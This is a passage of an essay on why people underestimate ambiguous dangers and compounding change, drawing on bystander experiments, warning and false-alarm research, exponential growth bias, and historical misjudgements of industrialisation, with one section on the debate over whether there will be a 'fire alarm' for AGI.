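Ripley describes the majority as "stunned and bewildered", citing Leach's *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency* (2004), which analyses witness statements and official inquiries into shipwrecks and aircraft accidents. Its abstract reports that witnesses often mention freezing but gives no percentages. The numbers probably go back to *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951), by the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst. As Jones and colleagues summarise his categories, 12% to 25% of people act effectively, 60% to 75% are "dazed, stunned, and bewildered", and 10% to 25% are highly agitated. Leach's wording and proportions are similar, but that is only circumstantial evidence that Leach took them from Tyhurst.

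If this is the origin, the figure has little to do with normalcy bias. Tyhurst was describing people during the impact of sudden, violent disasters such as earthquakes and explosions. People dazed by such a disaster do not doubt that it has happened. Leach attributes freezing to limits on how fast people can process information when events unfold in seconds, not to disbelief. Those limits cannot explain why someone dismisses a forecast about the next twenty years. Many disaster sociologists also reject the helpless, stunned survivor as a myth.

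The studies that did record responses to warnings give lower and more variable numbers. In Denver, between 22% and 38% of people carried on as before, depending on the message, and in Kalamazoo 18% ignored the warning. No single percentage describes how people respond to warnings, and none of these studies measured responses to forecasts of extreme change.

### The smoke-filled room

Most people in these studies were with others, and being with others can slow a person's response to danger. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They invited male Columbia University students to an interview about urban life and asked them to fill in a questionnaire while they waited. Smoke then began to enter the room through a wall vent. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror and ended the test after six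 minutes if nobody had reported the smoke, which by then was thick enough to obscure vision.

| People in the room | Trials | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 75% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 10% |

A group of three students should have raised the alarm more often than one student alone, because any of them could do it. If each had acted independently with a 75% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. Latané and Darley observed only 38%, which corresponds to a chance of about 15% per student. There were few groups, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

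In interviews afterwards, the students who had stayed put said they had decided that the smoke was not from a fire, and suggested it was steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog. Latané and Darley concluded that each student had looked to the others while trying to appear calm himself, so everyone saw calm faces and assumed the others knew the smoke was harmless. Other people's calm is good evidence if each of them has examined the smoke and judged it harmless, but almost no evidence if they are calm only because everyone else is, and a student in the room could not tell which was the case.

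Other research limits how far this result extends. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from several countries, which found that bystanders usually intervene in real fights and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. The difference may be that people can recognise a fight without checking how others react, while smoke from a vent could be many things. Forecasts of extreme change are ambiguous too, like the smoke, but people discuss them over years and can ask one another what they think, which the students seldom did.

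### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. He thought the alarm's main use was social, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

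Yudkowsky predicted that no event would do this for AGI. Until very near the end, respectable people would still be able to point out after each advance in AI that the new system lacked something essential. Even the builders of a technology may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he supervised the first one. At a conference where speakers had said that AGI was decades off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI.

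The examples are selective, since many other inventors believed they were close to success and were wrong. The argument also gives no reason to think that AGI is near, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. If there will be no alarm whether AGI is five years away or fifty, the absence of an alarm should not change a person's estimate of when it will arrive. The argument does undermine the plan of waiting until everyone agrees. Someone who intends to act later should be able to describe the event that would prompt them.

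Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She argued that fire alarms are a poor model for public discussion of AI, partly because people often ignore a ringing alarm and often leave burning buildings when none has sounded. She doubted that fear of embarrassment is the main thing holding people back, or that alarms work mainly by removing that fear. Groups can also start to act when somebody gathers better evidence or takes charge, or when they have agreed in advance what to do. On this view, concern about AI can build gradually, and people who are already worried can help it grow.

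The evacuation of the World Trade Center supports what Grace says about fires. Damaged equipment kept people in the north tower from hearing the order to evacuate, but most survivors started leaving within minutes, some because a colleague shouted at them. Since Yudkowsky wrote, AI has had something closer to a public alarm than he expected. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After that, people could raise the subject without seeming eccentric, but they hadn't agreed on what to do next, whereas everyone knows to leave the building when they hear a fire alarm.

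### Scientists who err on the side of least drama

The students in the smoke-filled room had no expertise to draw on, but the public usually relies on specialists to interpret an ambiguous danger, and specialists have reputations to protect. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), the historian of science Keynyn Brysse, with Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, examined how this affects climate research by comparing published projections, chiefly those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with later observations.

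Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists lean towards the less alarming estimate. Sea level is the clearest case. The IPCC's 2001 projections implied a best estimate of less than 2 millimetres of rise a year from 1993 to 2006, but satellites measured about 3.3. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted, though global temperature stayed within the projected range. The researchers found some overpredictions too, but fewer than underpredictions. They attributed this tendency to professional norms of restraint, scepticism and dispassion, which make a dramatic claim look unscientific even when the evidence supports it.

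Scientists have reason to think that colleagues and critics will punish them more for a false alarm than for failing to warn of a real danger. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic. The stratosphere then warmed, no hole appeared that spring, and critics accused the agency of scaremongering.

The evidence for a general bias is still thin. It comes from a handful of variables in one field, and because they all move with the same climate, they do not amount to many independent tests. Several climate models from around 2020 have since erred in the other direction by simulating warming that was too fast, and the IPCC gave them less weight in its 2021 projections. It would be a mistake to make every expert forecast more extreme by a fixed amount.

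Astronomers who proposed searching for asteroids and other objects that might hit the Earth faced open ridicule from politicians and journalists, which they called the "giggle factor". Three things helped end the ridicule. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues published chemical evidence that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1991 geologists identified a crater of the right age in Mexico. In July 1994 fragments of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter, leaving dark marks as large as the Earth that amateurs could see through small telescopes. By then the astronomers also had an affordable proposal, a telescope survey that a NASA panel had set out in 1992. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and it reached that goal by about 2011.

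Nobody sounded an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, so this history is closer to Grace's account. The search found no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the next century, which shows that taking a ridiculed danger seriously can lead people to judge it less likely. As with Pearl Harbor, though, people remember the case because of how it turned out, and most ideas that people laugh at never become respectable.

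### False alarms and the case for waiting

The main objection to criticizing people for staying calm is that most alarms are false. Even a good alarm will usually be wrong when it warns of a rare event. Suppose disasters occur on 1 day in 100, and an alarm sounds on 90% of the days when one is coming and on 5% of other days. The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 18, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. About 85% of its warnings are therefore false, and a listener is right to doubt each one.

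A doubtful warning can still be worth acting on, as the sandbags were. If leaving costs $500 and being caught costs the equivalent of $100,000, leaving is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 0.5%. Checking first may be better. It saves the $500 in the 85% of cases where the alarm is false, or about $423 on average. If the delay raises the chance of being caught by d when the danger is real, it costs an average of 0.15 × d × $100,000. So if checking settles the question, it is worth doing when d is less than about 3 percentage points. A Denver family with nearly three hours had time to make a telephone call. When another plane hit a Pan Am jet on the runway at Tenerife in 1977, the Pan Am passengers had about a minute before fire engulfed the cabin, which was too little time to check anything.

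Waiting also carries little risk when people watch closely and can still leave later. Sixteen days after earthquakes began at Mount St. Helens in 1980, researchers telephoned 173 residents of the area. More than half were hearing at least four reports about the volcano every day, but only two people had left home. The major eruption came about six weeks later. Waiting is dangerous when the harm grows while people look for confirmation, as it did in the early weeks of COVID-19.

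A false alarm does further harm if it teaches people to ignore later warnings. Thompson reports that observers blamed the heavy casualties of a 1985 cyclone in Bangladesh on earlier warnings that had proved unreliable. A training manual from the US Office for Victims of Crime describes communities that hear frequent warnings and gradually come to deny that disaster is imminent. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reports a similar effect in the laboratory. When he threatened people with an electric shock and then cancelled it, they showed less fear at the next threat.

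Field studies disagree about the size of the effect of false alarms. In 1996 officials ordered people to leave the South Carolina coast ahead of two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked residents about their decisions and reported in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that the false alarm had little influence on later ones. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found a larger effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). About three-quarters of American tornado warnings were false, but the share varied from place to place. Where it was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people. The two findings are compatible because hurricane evacuations are rare and memorable, and officials can explain a false alarm afterward, while tornado warnings come often and give people little time to think.

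Forecasters can reduce the damage from false alarms by stating a probability. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide whether to treat roads against ice, using advice from a forecasting system. Modest cuts in false alarms made little difference to how often participants followed the advice, but adding the chance of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. Astronomers already do this. In February 2025 they put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, and within days further observations had reduced it to almost nothing. The probability had been expected to rise first, because each new observation narrows the range of places where the asteroid could be, and the Earth fills a growing share of that range until it falls outside it. If the forecasts are calibrated,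 about 97 out of 100 such warnings will come to nothing without anyone having made a mistake.

Some people who raise alarms gain from exaggerating them. Frightening stories attract readers, researchers can win grants by studying a grave danger, and companies sell protection against it. When the Cold War ended, American nuclear weapons laboratories took an interest in deflecting asteroids with bombs, and critics suspected them of looking for new work. The suspicion was fair, but it was not evidence about how many asteroids there were. Incentives can also keep people silent, as when a manufacturer fears regulation or a scientist fears ridicule.

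A listener can account for both kinds of incentive by assigning a likelihood ratio to a source's silence as well as to its warnings. The figures below are invented, and the prior is 5%.

| Source | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious scientists | 30% | 1% | 61% | 3.6% |
| A company selling protection | 95% | 60% | 7.7% | 0.7% |

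The listener should barely respond to the company's warning, though its silence would be quite reassuring. The scientists' warning, by contrast, deserves a large response, but a listener who takes comfort from their silence is making the same mistake as the students who took comfort from each other's calm.

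## Why compounding growth is underestimated

People who believe a warning can still underestimate the danger if it grows by compounding. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when its growth compounds. If something grows by 30% in each of ten periods, each increase applies to everything accumulated so far, and the quantity ends at 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8 times its starting size. Someone who instead adds 30% of the starting amount each time, as with simple interest, gets only 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4 times.

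Many people's answers fall somewhere between the two. The economists Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe such people with one number, α, which runs from 0 for simple interest to 1 for full compounding. If a quantity grows at a constant rate i for T periods, a person with accuracy α expects it to be multiplied by

**(1 + αi)ᵀ + (1 − α)iT**

The first term compounds a fraction α of the growth, and the second adds the rest without compounding it. In the example, a half-biased person (α = 0.5) would estimate 1.15¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 ≈ 4.0 + 1.5 = 5.5. This is much closer to the linear estimate of 4 than to the true value of 13.8, so even a person who half understands compounding misses most of its effect.

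The error increases with the growth rate and the length of time, so the bias has little effect on forecasts of ordinary growth but makes forecasts of explosive growth far too low. Over 20 years, a fully biased person, who ignores compounding, expects an economy growing at 3% a year to reach 1.6 times its starting size instead of 1.8, and one growing at 30% to reach 7 times instead of 190.

### What the experiments measured

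The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years and asked for its value five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the same growth would take it to about 22,000. According to the summary in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978), people continued the series at a constant growth rate but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent, which in this example gives an answer of about 400 or less.

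People might also give a low answer because they reasonably doubt that pollution can keep rising at that pace, not because they fail to compound. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, McKenzie and Liersch (2011) removed this ambiguity by telling 99 students the interest rate and asking how much regular savings would be worth. On average, 90% of the students underestimated the total. For $400 a month at 10% interest for 40 years, the median answer was about $2.2 million too low.

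Calculators made almost no difference. Most of the students with a calculator added up the deposits and then added 10% once, which gives $211,200, a worse estimate than simple interest would give. All of them still thought they would have done worse without the calculator.

Levy and Tasoff tested a broader sample, 569 American adults, and paid them for accuracy. One question was what fixed sum would equal $100 after 20 periods of growth at 10%. The correct answer is $673, and simple interest gives $300. Participants had a week and could use any tool or ask anyone for help. The median α was 0.53, where 0 means simple interest and 1 means full compounding. A third of participants had an α of 0, and only 4% were fully accurate. The payments were at most 80 cents a question, so people may take more care over a mortgage. But α did not correlate with age or education, which suggests that ordinary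 experience does not correct the bias.

It is harder to show that the bias affects what people do with their money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 in which people estimated the total repayments on a $1,000 loan paid back in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that total implied. A person might say $1,200 and 20%, but the true rate would be about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the loan each month and so owes far less than $1,000 on average. The estimated rate was too low in 98% of answers, and households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less.

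McKenzie and Liersch doubt that this question measures exponential growth bias, because forgetting that the debt shrinks is a different mistake from failing to compound. Their objection is fair, but Levy and Tasoff found a similar pattern with a more direct measure of the bias. Fully accurate people had 55% to 90% more savings than fully biased people of similar income, education and age, though some of the accurate people may have learned about compounding by watching their savings grow.

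### The first weeks of COVID-19

In March 2020, reported coronavirus infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to about 200,000. That is roughly twelve doublings in a month, though wider testing accounts for part of the rise. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans in the second half of that month.

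Lammers and colleagues asked participants to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses formed nearly a straight line, which was too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. The guesses were about the past, so doubts about whether the growth would continue cannot explain them. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. The researchers connect this with President Trump's remarks playing down the virus, but they did not test what caused the difference.

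The other two studies tried to correct the error. In one, a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days, and that many people forget this, made participants' guesses about the past week more accurate. In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Half of the participants first estimated the number at three-day intervals, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the final number. In both studies, the participants who received help also supported social distancing more.

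Higher estimates were not necessarily better forecasts. Cases that double every three days increase 32-fold in fifteen days, so the 200,000 cases at the end of March would have become 6.4 million by mid-April. The reported total was about 640,000. Americans had begun to stay at home, and growth had slowed. The help made participants better at working out what a doubling time implies, but they still had to judge how long the doubling would last.

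### What reduces the bias

People underestimate compounding growth less when they are given a doubling time instead of a growth rate. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people how far an infection would spread if it grew by 26% a day or, equivalently, doubled every three days. Either way, 974 cases become about a million after 30 days.

| Question | Description | Share who underestimated | Median answer | Correct answer |
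|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Slow spread | Doubles every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| Fast spread | 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Fast spread | Doubles every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | From 26% to 9% a day | 94% | 8,600 | 986,330 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | From doubling every 3 days to every 8 | 87% | 82,000 | 984,271 |

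People did worst when estimating the benefit of slowing the infection. In the group that heard growth rates, the median answer was less than 1% of the correct answer. The same error would lead someone to undervalue any early measure that slows a compounding harm, including one they already support.

A logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, turns exponential growth into a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 participants extrapolated epidemic curves. They underestimated most on an ordinary scale and when the epidemic was further along, while some of their estimates on logarithmic scales came close to the correct values. Showing a series in decline also helps, according to Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), although even then only about a quarter of people who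 saw numbers extrapolated correctly. But Wagenaar and Timmers found that giving people more data points did not improve their answers, and Levy and Tasoff found no improvement from an ordinary graph of how $100 grows.

### Negligible until shortly before it dominates

A quantity that keeps doubling stays far below its final size for most of that time. If weeds double their area every day and will cover a pond on day 30, they cover half of it on day 29, about 3% on day 25 and 0.1% on day 20. A visitor on day 20 would see almost no weeds and might reasonably think that nothing had grown in the first two-thirds of the time.

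Suppose an industry uses 1% of a country's electricity, and its use grows by 30% a year while total supply stays the same. After 15 years it needs 51% of the supply. Someone who assumes that use will rise each year by the same 0.3 percentage points as in the first year expects only 5.5%, which sounds like a minor problem for planners. So small size today is poor evidence that a process will stay unimportant, unless one also knows how fast it is growing. But most small things never become dominant, and anyone who forecasts that one will has to show that its growth can continue.

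Exponential growth bias can explain only some disbelief in extreme change, because it affects people who accept a growth rate and then misjudge its consequences. The economists who expected 3.5% growth even with very capable AI were forecasting the rate itself, which requires no compounding, so their disagreement with those who expect 30% must have another cause. The experiments also used savings, infections and invented series, so it is an inference that people misjudge trends in technology by as much.

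### Projecting past the bend

Correcting the bias can lead people to overestimate growth. Growth usually meets a limit, even though a straight line on a logarithmic chart looks as if it could go on for ever. Schonger and Sele note that most or all of the processes in such experiments have a limited carrying capacity, so a logistic curve may describe the long run better.

A logistic curve rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. If x is the quantity and K is the ceiling, the proportional growth rate is r(1 − x/K). This is almost exactly r, the constant rate of exponential growth, while x is a tiny fraction of K. It falls to r/2 at half the ceiling and is close to zero near the ceiling. At every point, the curve is below the exponential it started on by the fraction x/K, so at 3% of the ceiling it is only 3% below that exponential.

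| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 113 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4,503 | 891 |

With measurements accurate to 5%, nobody could tell these three curves apart after five doublings. After seven, the curve with the lower ceiling starts to be distinguishable, but the one with the higher ceiling still isn't. A good fit to past data is almost no evidence that growth will continue, or that it will soon slow, because both kinds of curve would have fitted nearly as well.

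The speed of human travel shows how compounding growth can lead forecasters to predict too little or too much. Stephenson's locomotive *Rocket* reached about 48 km/h in 1829, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 40,000 km/h in 1969. That is almost ten doublings in 140 years, or about one every 14 years. No crew has gone much faster since, though continuing the trend would have predicted a speed of nearly 600,000 km/h by 2025.

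Someone who expected the bend earlier could also have been wrong. In 1947 Chuck Yeager flew slightly faster than sound, at about 1,100 km/h. Because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, a forecaster might have taken the sound barrier for the ceiling. This would have been nearly right for airliners. The Boeing 707 entered service in 1958 at roughly 900 km/h, and today's airliners are no faster. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but no supersonic airliner replaced it. But the record for the fastest crew rose another 35-fold in the 22 years after Yeager's flight. The forecast's accuracy therefore depended on whether "speed" meant the speed of commercial travel or the highest speed a government could achieve even once.

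Evidence about what causes growth can distinguish the two curves long before the data can. For rockets, the physics was known decades before Apollo. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket with exhaust speed u must start with e^(v/u) times its final mass to reach speed v. With a good chemical fuel, u is about 4.5 km/s, so reaching Apollo's 11 km/s takes a starting mass about 12 times the final mass. Doubling the speed squares that ratio, to about 130, and doubling it again raises the ratio to about 17,600. For speed to keep growing exponentially, fuel would therefore have had to grow far faster than exponentially.

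Growth also depends on how much further gains are worth. On a journey that takes 16 hours, doubling the speed saves 8 hours, and the next doubling saves only 4. If each doubling also costs more than the last, buyers will stop paying for more speed before engineers run out of ways to provide it.

A forecaster can also look at places where the process has gone further. World population growth sped up until the 1960s, when it peaked at about 2% a year, and has since fallen below 1%. Birth rates had fallen much earlier in richer countries, which gave forecasters a reason to expect the same elsewhere. In an epidemic, forecasters can look at a country that was infected sooner, provided that its people responded in a similar way.

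When a resource limits growth, its size has less effect than one might expect on when growth slows. The number of doublings left is log₂(K/x), where K is the ceiling and x is the current level, so a forecaster who underestimates the ceiling tenfold is wrong by only 3.3 doublings, or under nine years at 30% annual growth. The error in the final level is still tenfold. In the electricity example, the industry would be using the whole supply after about 17 and a half years. Unless supply grows, the industry's growth must slow by then, but it would already have transformed the country's use of power.

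A trend can continue past the limit of one method if another method replaces it. In 1947 there was good evidence that this would happen, because the German V-2 rocket had exceeded 5,000 km/h during the war. In 1969 the best candidate for a replacement was the nuclear rocket, which American engineers were testing on the ground. Its exhaust was about twice as fast as a chemical rocket's, so with the same ratio of starting to final mass it would have doubled the speed once, enough to continue the old trend for about 14 years.

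## How industrialisation and electrification were judged at the time

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the early industrial revolution, published their main works between 1776 and 1817, while Britain was becoming the first industrial country. They thought they knew what limit would stop its growth, and none of them expected ordinary people's incomes to keep rising for two centuries. A hundred years after Smith, engineers disputed whether electricity could light a home, and some of the best informed thought it could not do so at a reasonable cost. Both disputes appear in collections of mistaken predictions. We can't use these collections to estimate how often sceptics are wrong, because their compilers pick only the mistakes. But the participants explained their reasoning in detail, so we can find the step that failed.

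### Why Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected growth to end

Economists call an economy that has stopped growing a stationary state. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith described one as a country that had "acquired that full complement of riches" which its soil, climate and situation allowed. Wages and profits there would both be low.

The argument starts from the fact that production needs labour, capital and land, and a country can add workers and tools but not land. The economic historian Wrigley explains in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that this limit mattered so much because clothes, shoes and ships were made from plants and animals, and iron was smelted with charcoal, which came from wood. More cloth therefore required more pasture, and more iron required more woodland, which left less land for growing food.

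Ricardo worked out the consequences in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1817). To simplify his argument, suppose a worker needs 5 sacks of grain a year to live on, and produces 10 on the best land, 8 on middling land and 6 on poor land. While farmers use only the best land, each worker brings them a profit of 5 sacks on wages of 5, or 100%. As the population grows, farmers move on to middling land, where the profit is 60%, and then to poor land, where it is 20%. Owners of better land can charge the difference as rent, so no farmer earns more than 20%. Once the next plot would yield only 5 sacks, hiring another worker brings no profit, and growth stops. A better plough that raised every yield by a fifth would restart growth, but only until farmers reached land that yielded 5 sacks even with the new plough. Ricardo thought the laws of nature made this result permanent.

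In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued that people have more surviving children when food is plentiful, so population grows exponentially while the food supply grows only linearly. If population doubles every 25 years and food rises by its original amount in the same time, then after two centuries there are 256 times as many people and 9 times as much food. He concluded that hunger and disease must stop the growth long before that, so a rise in wages cannot last.

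The historical record supported these economists, since according to Wrigley all past experience suggested that growth would set off changes that stopped it. The most recent example was the Netherlands, which had been the richest country in Europe. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) points out that Smith saw Britain as following the Dutch path, and that the comparison was a good one. About 27.5% of the English lived in towns of 5,000 or more people in 1800, a share the Dutch had nearly reached by 1600. The Dutch share then rose to 33.9% in 1700 but fell to 29.5% in 1800, as their economy stagnated. Someone forecasting Britain's future in 1776 from the closest precedent would have expected it to stagnate too.

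### How coal removed the premise

Wrigley regards the reasoning as sound for every economy before the industrial revolution. It failed for Britain because production stopped depending on what plants could grow in a year. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, he describes the constraint in terms of energy. Food for workers, fodder for horses and wood for fires all came from plants, which capture less than 0.5% of the sunlight that reaches them. Coal also comes from plants, but ones that grew over millions of years, so miners could extract far more energy in a year than the country's fields and woods could capture. To make as much iron with charcoal as they made with coal in the mid-19th century, British ironmasters would have needed to cover the whole of Britain with trees.

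Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales show how early the change began.

| Period | People and draught animals (terajoules a year) | Coal (terajoules a year) | Coal's share of all energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 35,960 | 6,930 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 60,110 | 84,000 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 63,370 | 140,810 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 76,100 | 408,680 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 117,890 | 1,689,100 | 92% |

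Coal therefore already supplied more than half of the country's energy when Smith wrote. He remarked that British manufacturers had mostly settled in the coal districts, but he explained this by the cost of keeping workers warm, which affected their wages. That was a reasonable view in 1776, because coal was then mainly a source of heat. Muscles, wind and water still did nearly all the mechanical work, and the inefficient steam engines of the time mostly pumped water out of mines. Nobody had statistics like those in the table, which historians compiled more than two centuries later.

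The growth was also hard to notice. Economic historians once thought that British output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831. Wrigley reports that Nicholas Crafts later reduced this figure to 29%, or about 0.35% a year. At that rate, a few bad harvests or a war could hide the trend. Wrigley imagines a man in the 1790s who knows all about the French Revolution and would be astonished to learn that he is living through a more important one in Britain.

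Some historians doubt that coal was decisive. Gregory Clark and David Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution* (2007), concluded from coal rents and fuel prices that owning coal reserves added a negligible amount to English incomes in the period. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), gives large roles to both coal and imports from the Americas, and estimates that by 1830 Britain would have needed more than 23 million acres of pasture to replace its American cotton with wool. Historians dispute which escape from the limits of Britain's own land mattered most, but Ricardo's premise had failed either way, since imported cotton also frees a country from those limits.

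The economist William Stanley Jevons applied Ricardo's reasoning to coal itself. In *The Coal Question* (1865) he calculated that if British coal consumption kept growing by 3.5% a year, it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million in 1961. He thought this impossible, and concluded that Britain would have to stop growing as miners dug deeper and coal became more expensive. He was right that coal use could not keep growing at that rate, and British output peaked in 1913 at less than 300 million tons. But incomes continued to rise, because engineers found ways to get more from each ton and because oil, which Jevons had dismissed as a substitute, became cheap.

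### Were the economists blind to the change?

Wrigley argues that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo were unaware of the industrial revolution and all rejected the possibility of one. Other historians disagree. Samuel Hollander, in *The Economics of Adam Smith* (1973), argues that Smith knew a lot about the new industrial techniques. Maxine Berg, in *The Machinery Question and the Making of Political Economy* (1980), shows that machines were a central subject for economists from 1815, and that many of them expected technical improvement to continue.

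The original texts give this side some support. Smith added that perhaps no country had yet reached its full complement of riches, and thought China's laws had stopped its growth before it reached its potential. Ricardo wrote that the fall in profits was "happily checked at repeated intervals by the improvements in machinery". He went furthest in an 1820 encyclopaedia article, where he wrote that if a country could import its food in exchange for manufactured goods, "it is difficult to say where the limit is" to its wealth. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* in which he changed his mind and conceded that machinery could harm workers.

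So the economists saw the machines and did not think growth would end soon. Wrigley's claim is still right about the size of what followed, because they treated inventions as interruptions to a decline, and none of them described a country in which each generation expects to be much richer than the last. Ricardo's remark about imports also shows that he could have reached a different conclusion from his own model by asking what would happen if the supply of land, or of the things produced from it, were no longer fixed.

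The optimists Malthus was answering did not have better arguments. William Godwin suggested in *Political Justice* (1793) that the mind would gain such power over the body that people might stop dying, and that they would then stop having children. Malthus was right to reject this. Godwin was closer to the truth in expecting plenty than Malthus was in expecting hunger, but Godwin's reasoning did not involve coal, steam or trade, so a reader in 1798 had little reason to prefer his view.

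### Macaulay's forecast for 1930

Readers in 1830 had better evidence. That January, the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay reviewed a book by the poet Robert Southey, who believed that factories were ruining the English people. Macaulay replied with figures on poverty and mortality, then described what Britain might be like in 1930. He wrote that "many people would think us insane" if he prophesied these things, but immediately added that he was prophesying nothing.

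| What Macaulay described for 1930 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fifty million people in the British Isles, about twice as many as in 1830 | About 49 million |
| People better fed, clothed and housed | Correct: output per head was about three times as high |
| Machines in every house, built on principles not yet discovered | Partly correct: about a third of homes had electricity |
| No roads except railways, and no travel except by steam | Wrong: Britons owned about a million private cars |
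| A national debt that the country could easily repay in a year or two | Wrong: after the First World War, the debt exceeded a year's national income |
| Farming up to the top of Ben Nevis | Wrong |

Macaulay predicted general prosperity more accurately than particular technologies. Even his mistake about steam came from expecting too little change, since he assumed the newest technology of 1830 would still be the newest in 1930. His remark about undiscovered principles was lucky, because Michael Faraday found the principle of the electric generator in 1831.

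Macaulay defended the forecast by arguing that if someone had told Parliament in 1720 how rich and populous England would be in 1830, the members would have believed it no more than they believed *Gulliver's Travels*, even though it would have been true. That a similar description of 1930 sounded absurd was therefore poor evidence against it. The growth he had in mind was also modest by later standards. Output per head triples in a century if it grows by 1.1% a year, so his readers may have found the forecast insane partly because they underestimated compounding.

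Macaulay's argument from past improvement could easily have failed. A Dutchman who used the same argument in 1670, after a century of extraordinary growth, would have been wrong about the next hundred years. Macaulay asked why people who saw only improvement behind them should expect only deterioration ahead, but he did not show that the improvement would continue. Ricardo had given a reason it might not, which Macaulay did not refute.

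### The dispute over subdividing the electric light

In the 1870s the only practical electric light was the arc lamp, in which a current jumps between two carbon rods. According to History Today's *The Rise of the Electricity Supply Industry*, arc lamps were too bright for homes and could drop pieces of white-hot carbon. A gas burner gave about 15 candles of light, while one American machine of 1878 ran eight arc lamps of 4,000 candles each. Engineers wanted to "subdivide" the electric light, which meant running hundreds of small lamps from one machine.

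Thomas Edison saw that machine in September 1878. Within days he told a New York newspaper that he could run a thousand lamps, or even ten thousand, from a single generator, and would show how in a few weeks. When the news reached London in October, some gas shares fell by 12%. Pope's *Evolution of the Electric Incandescent Lamp* (1889) reprints the reports, though Pope was a partisan of Edison's rivals William Sawyer and Albon Man. A large Scottish bank had also failed in October, so Edison did not cause the whole fall in gas shares.

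The patents support Pope's main criticism, that Edison had not solved the problem. His lamp was a platinum wire with a thermostat to keep it from melting, an idea other inventors had already tried. In November 1878 he dismissed carbon, the material that later worked. The physicist George Barker nevertheless visited the laboratory that month and announced that the practicability of Edison's scheme was "beyond question". One of Edison's associates promised that the system would be lighting private houses in New York within a year. Sceptics were right to doubt these announcements in 1878. The first central station in New York did not open until September 1882, almost four years later.

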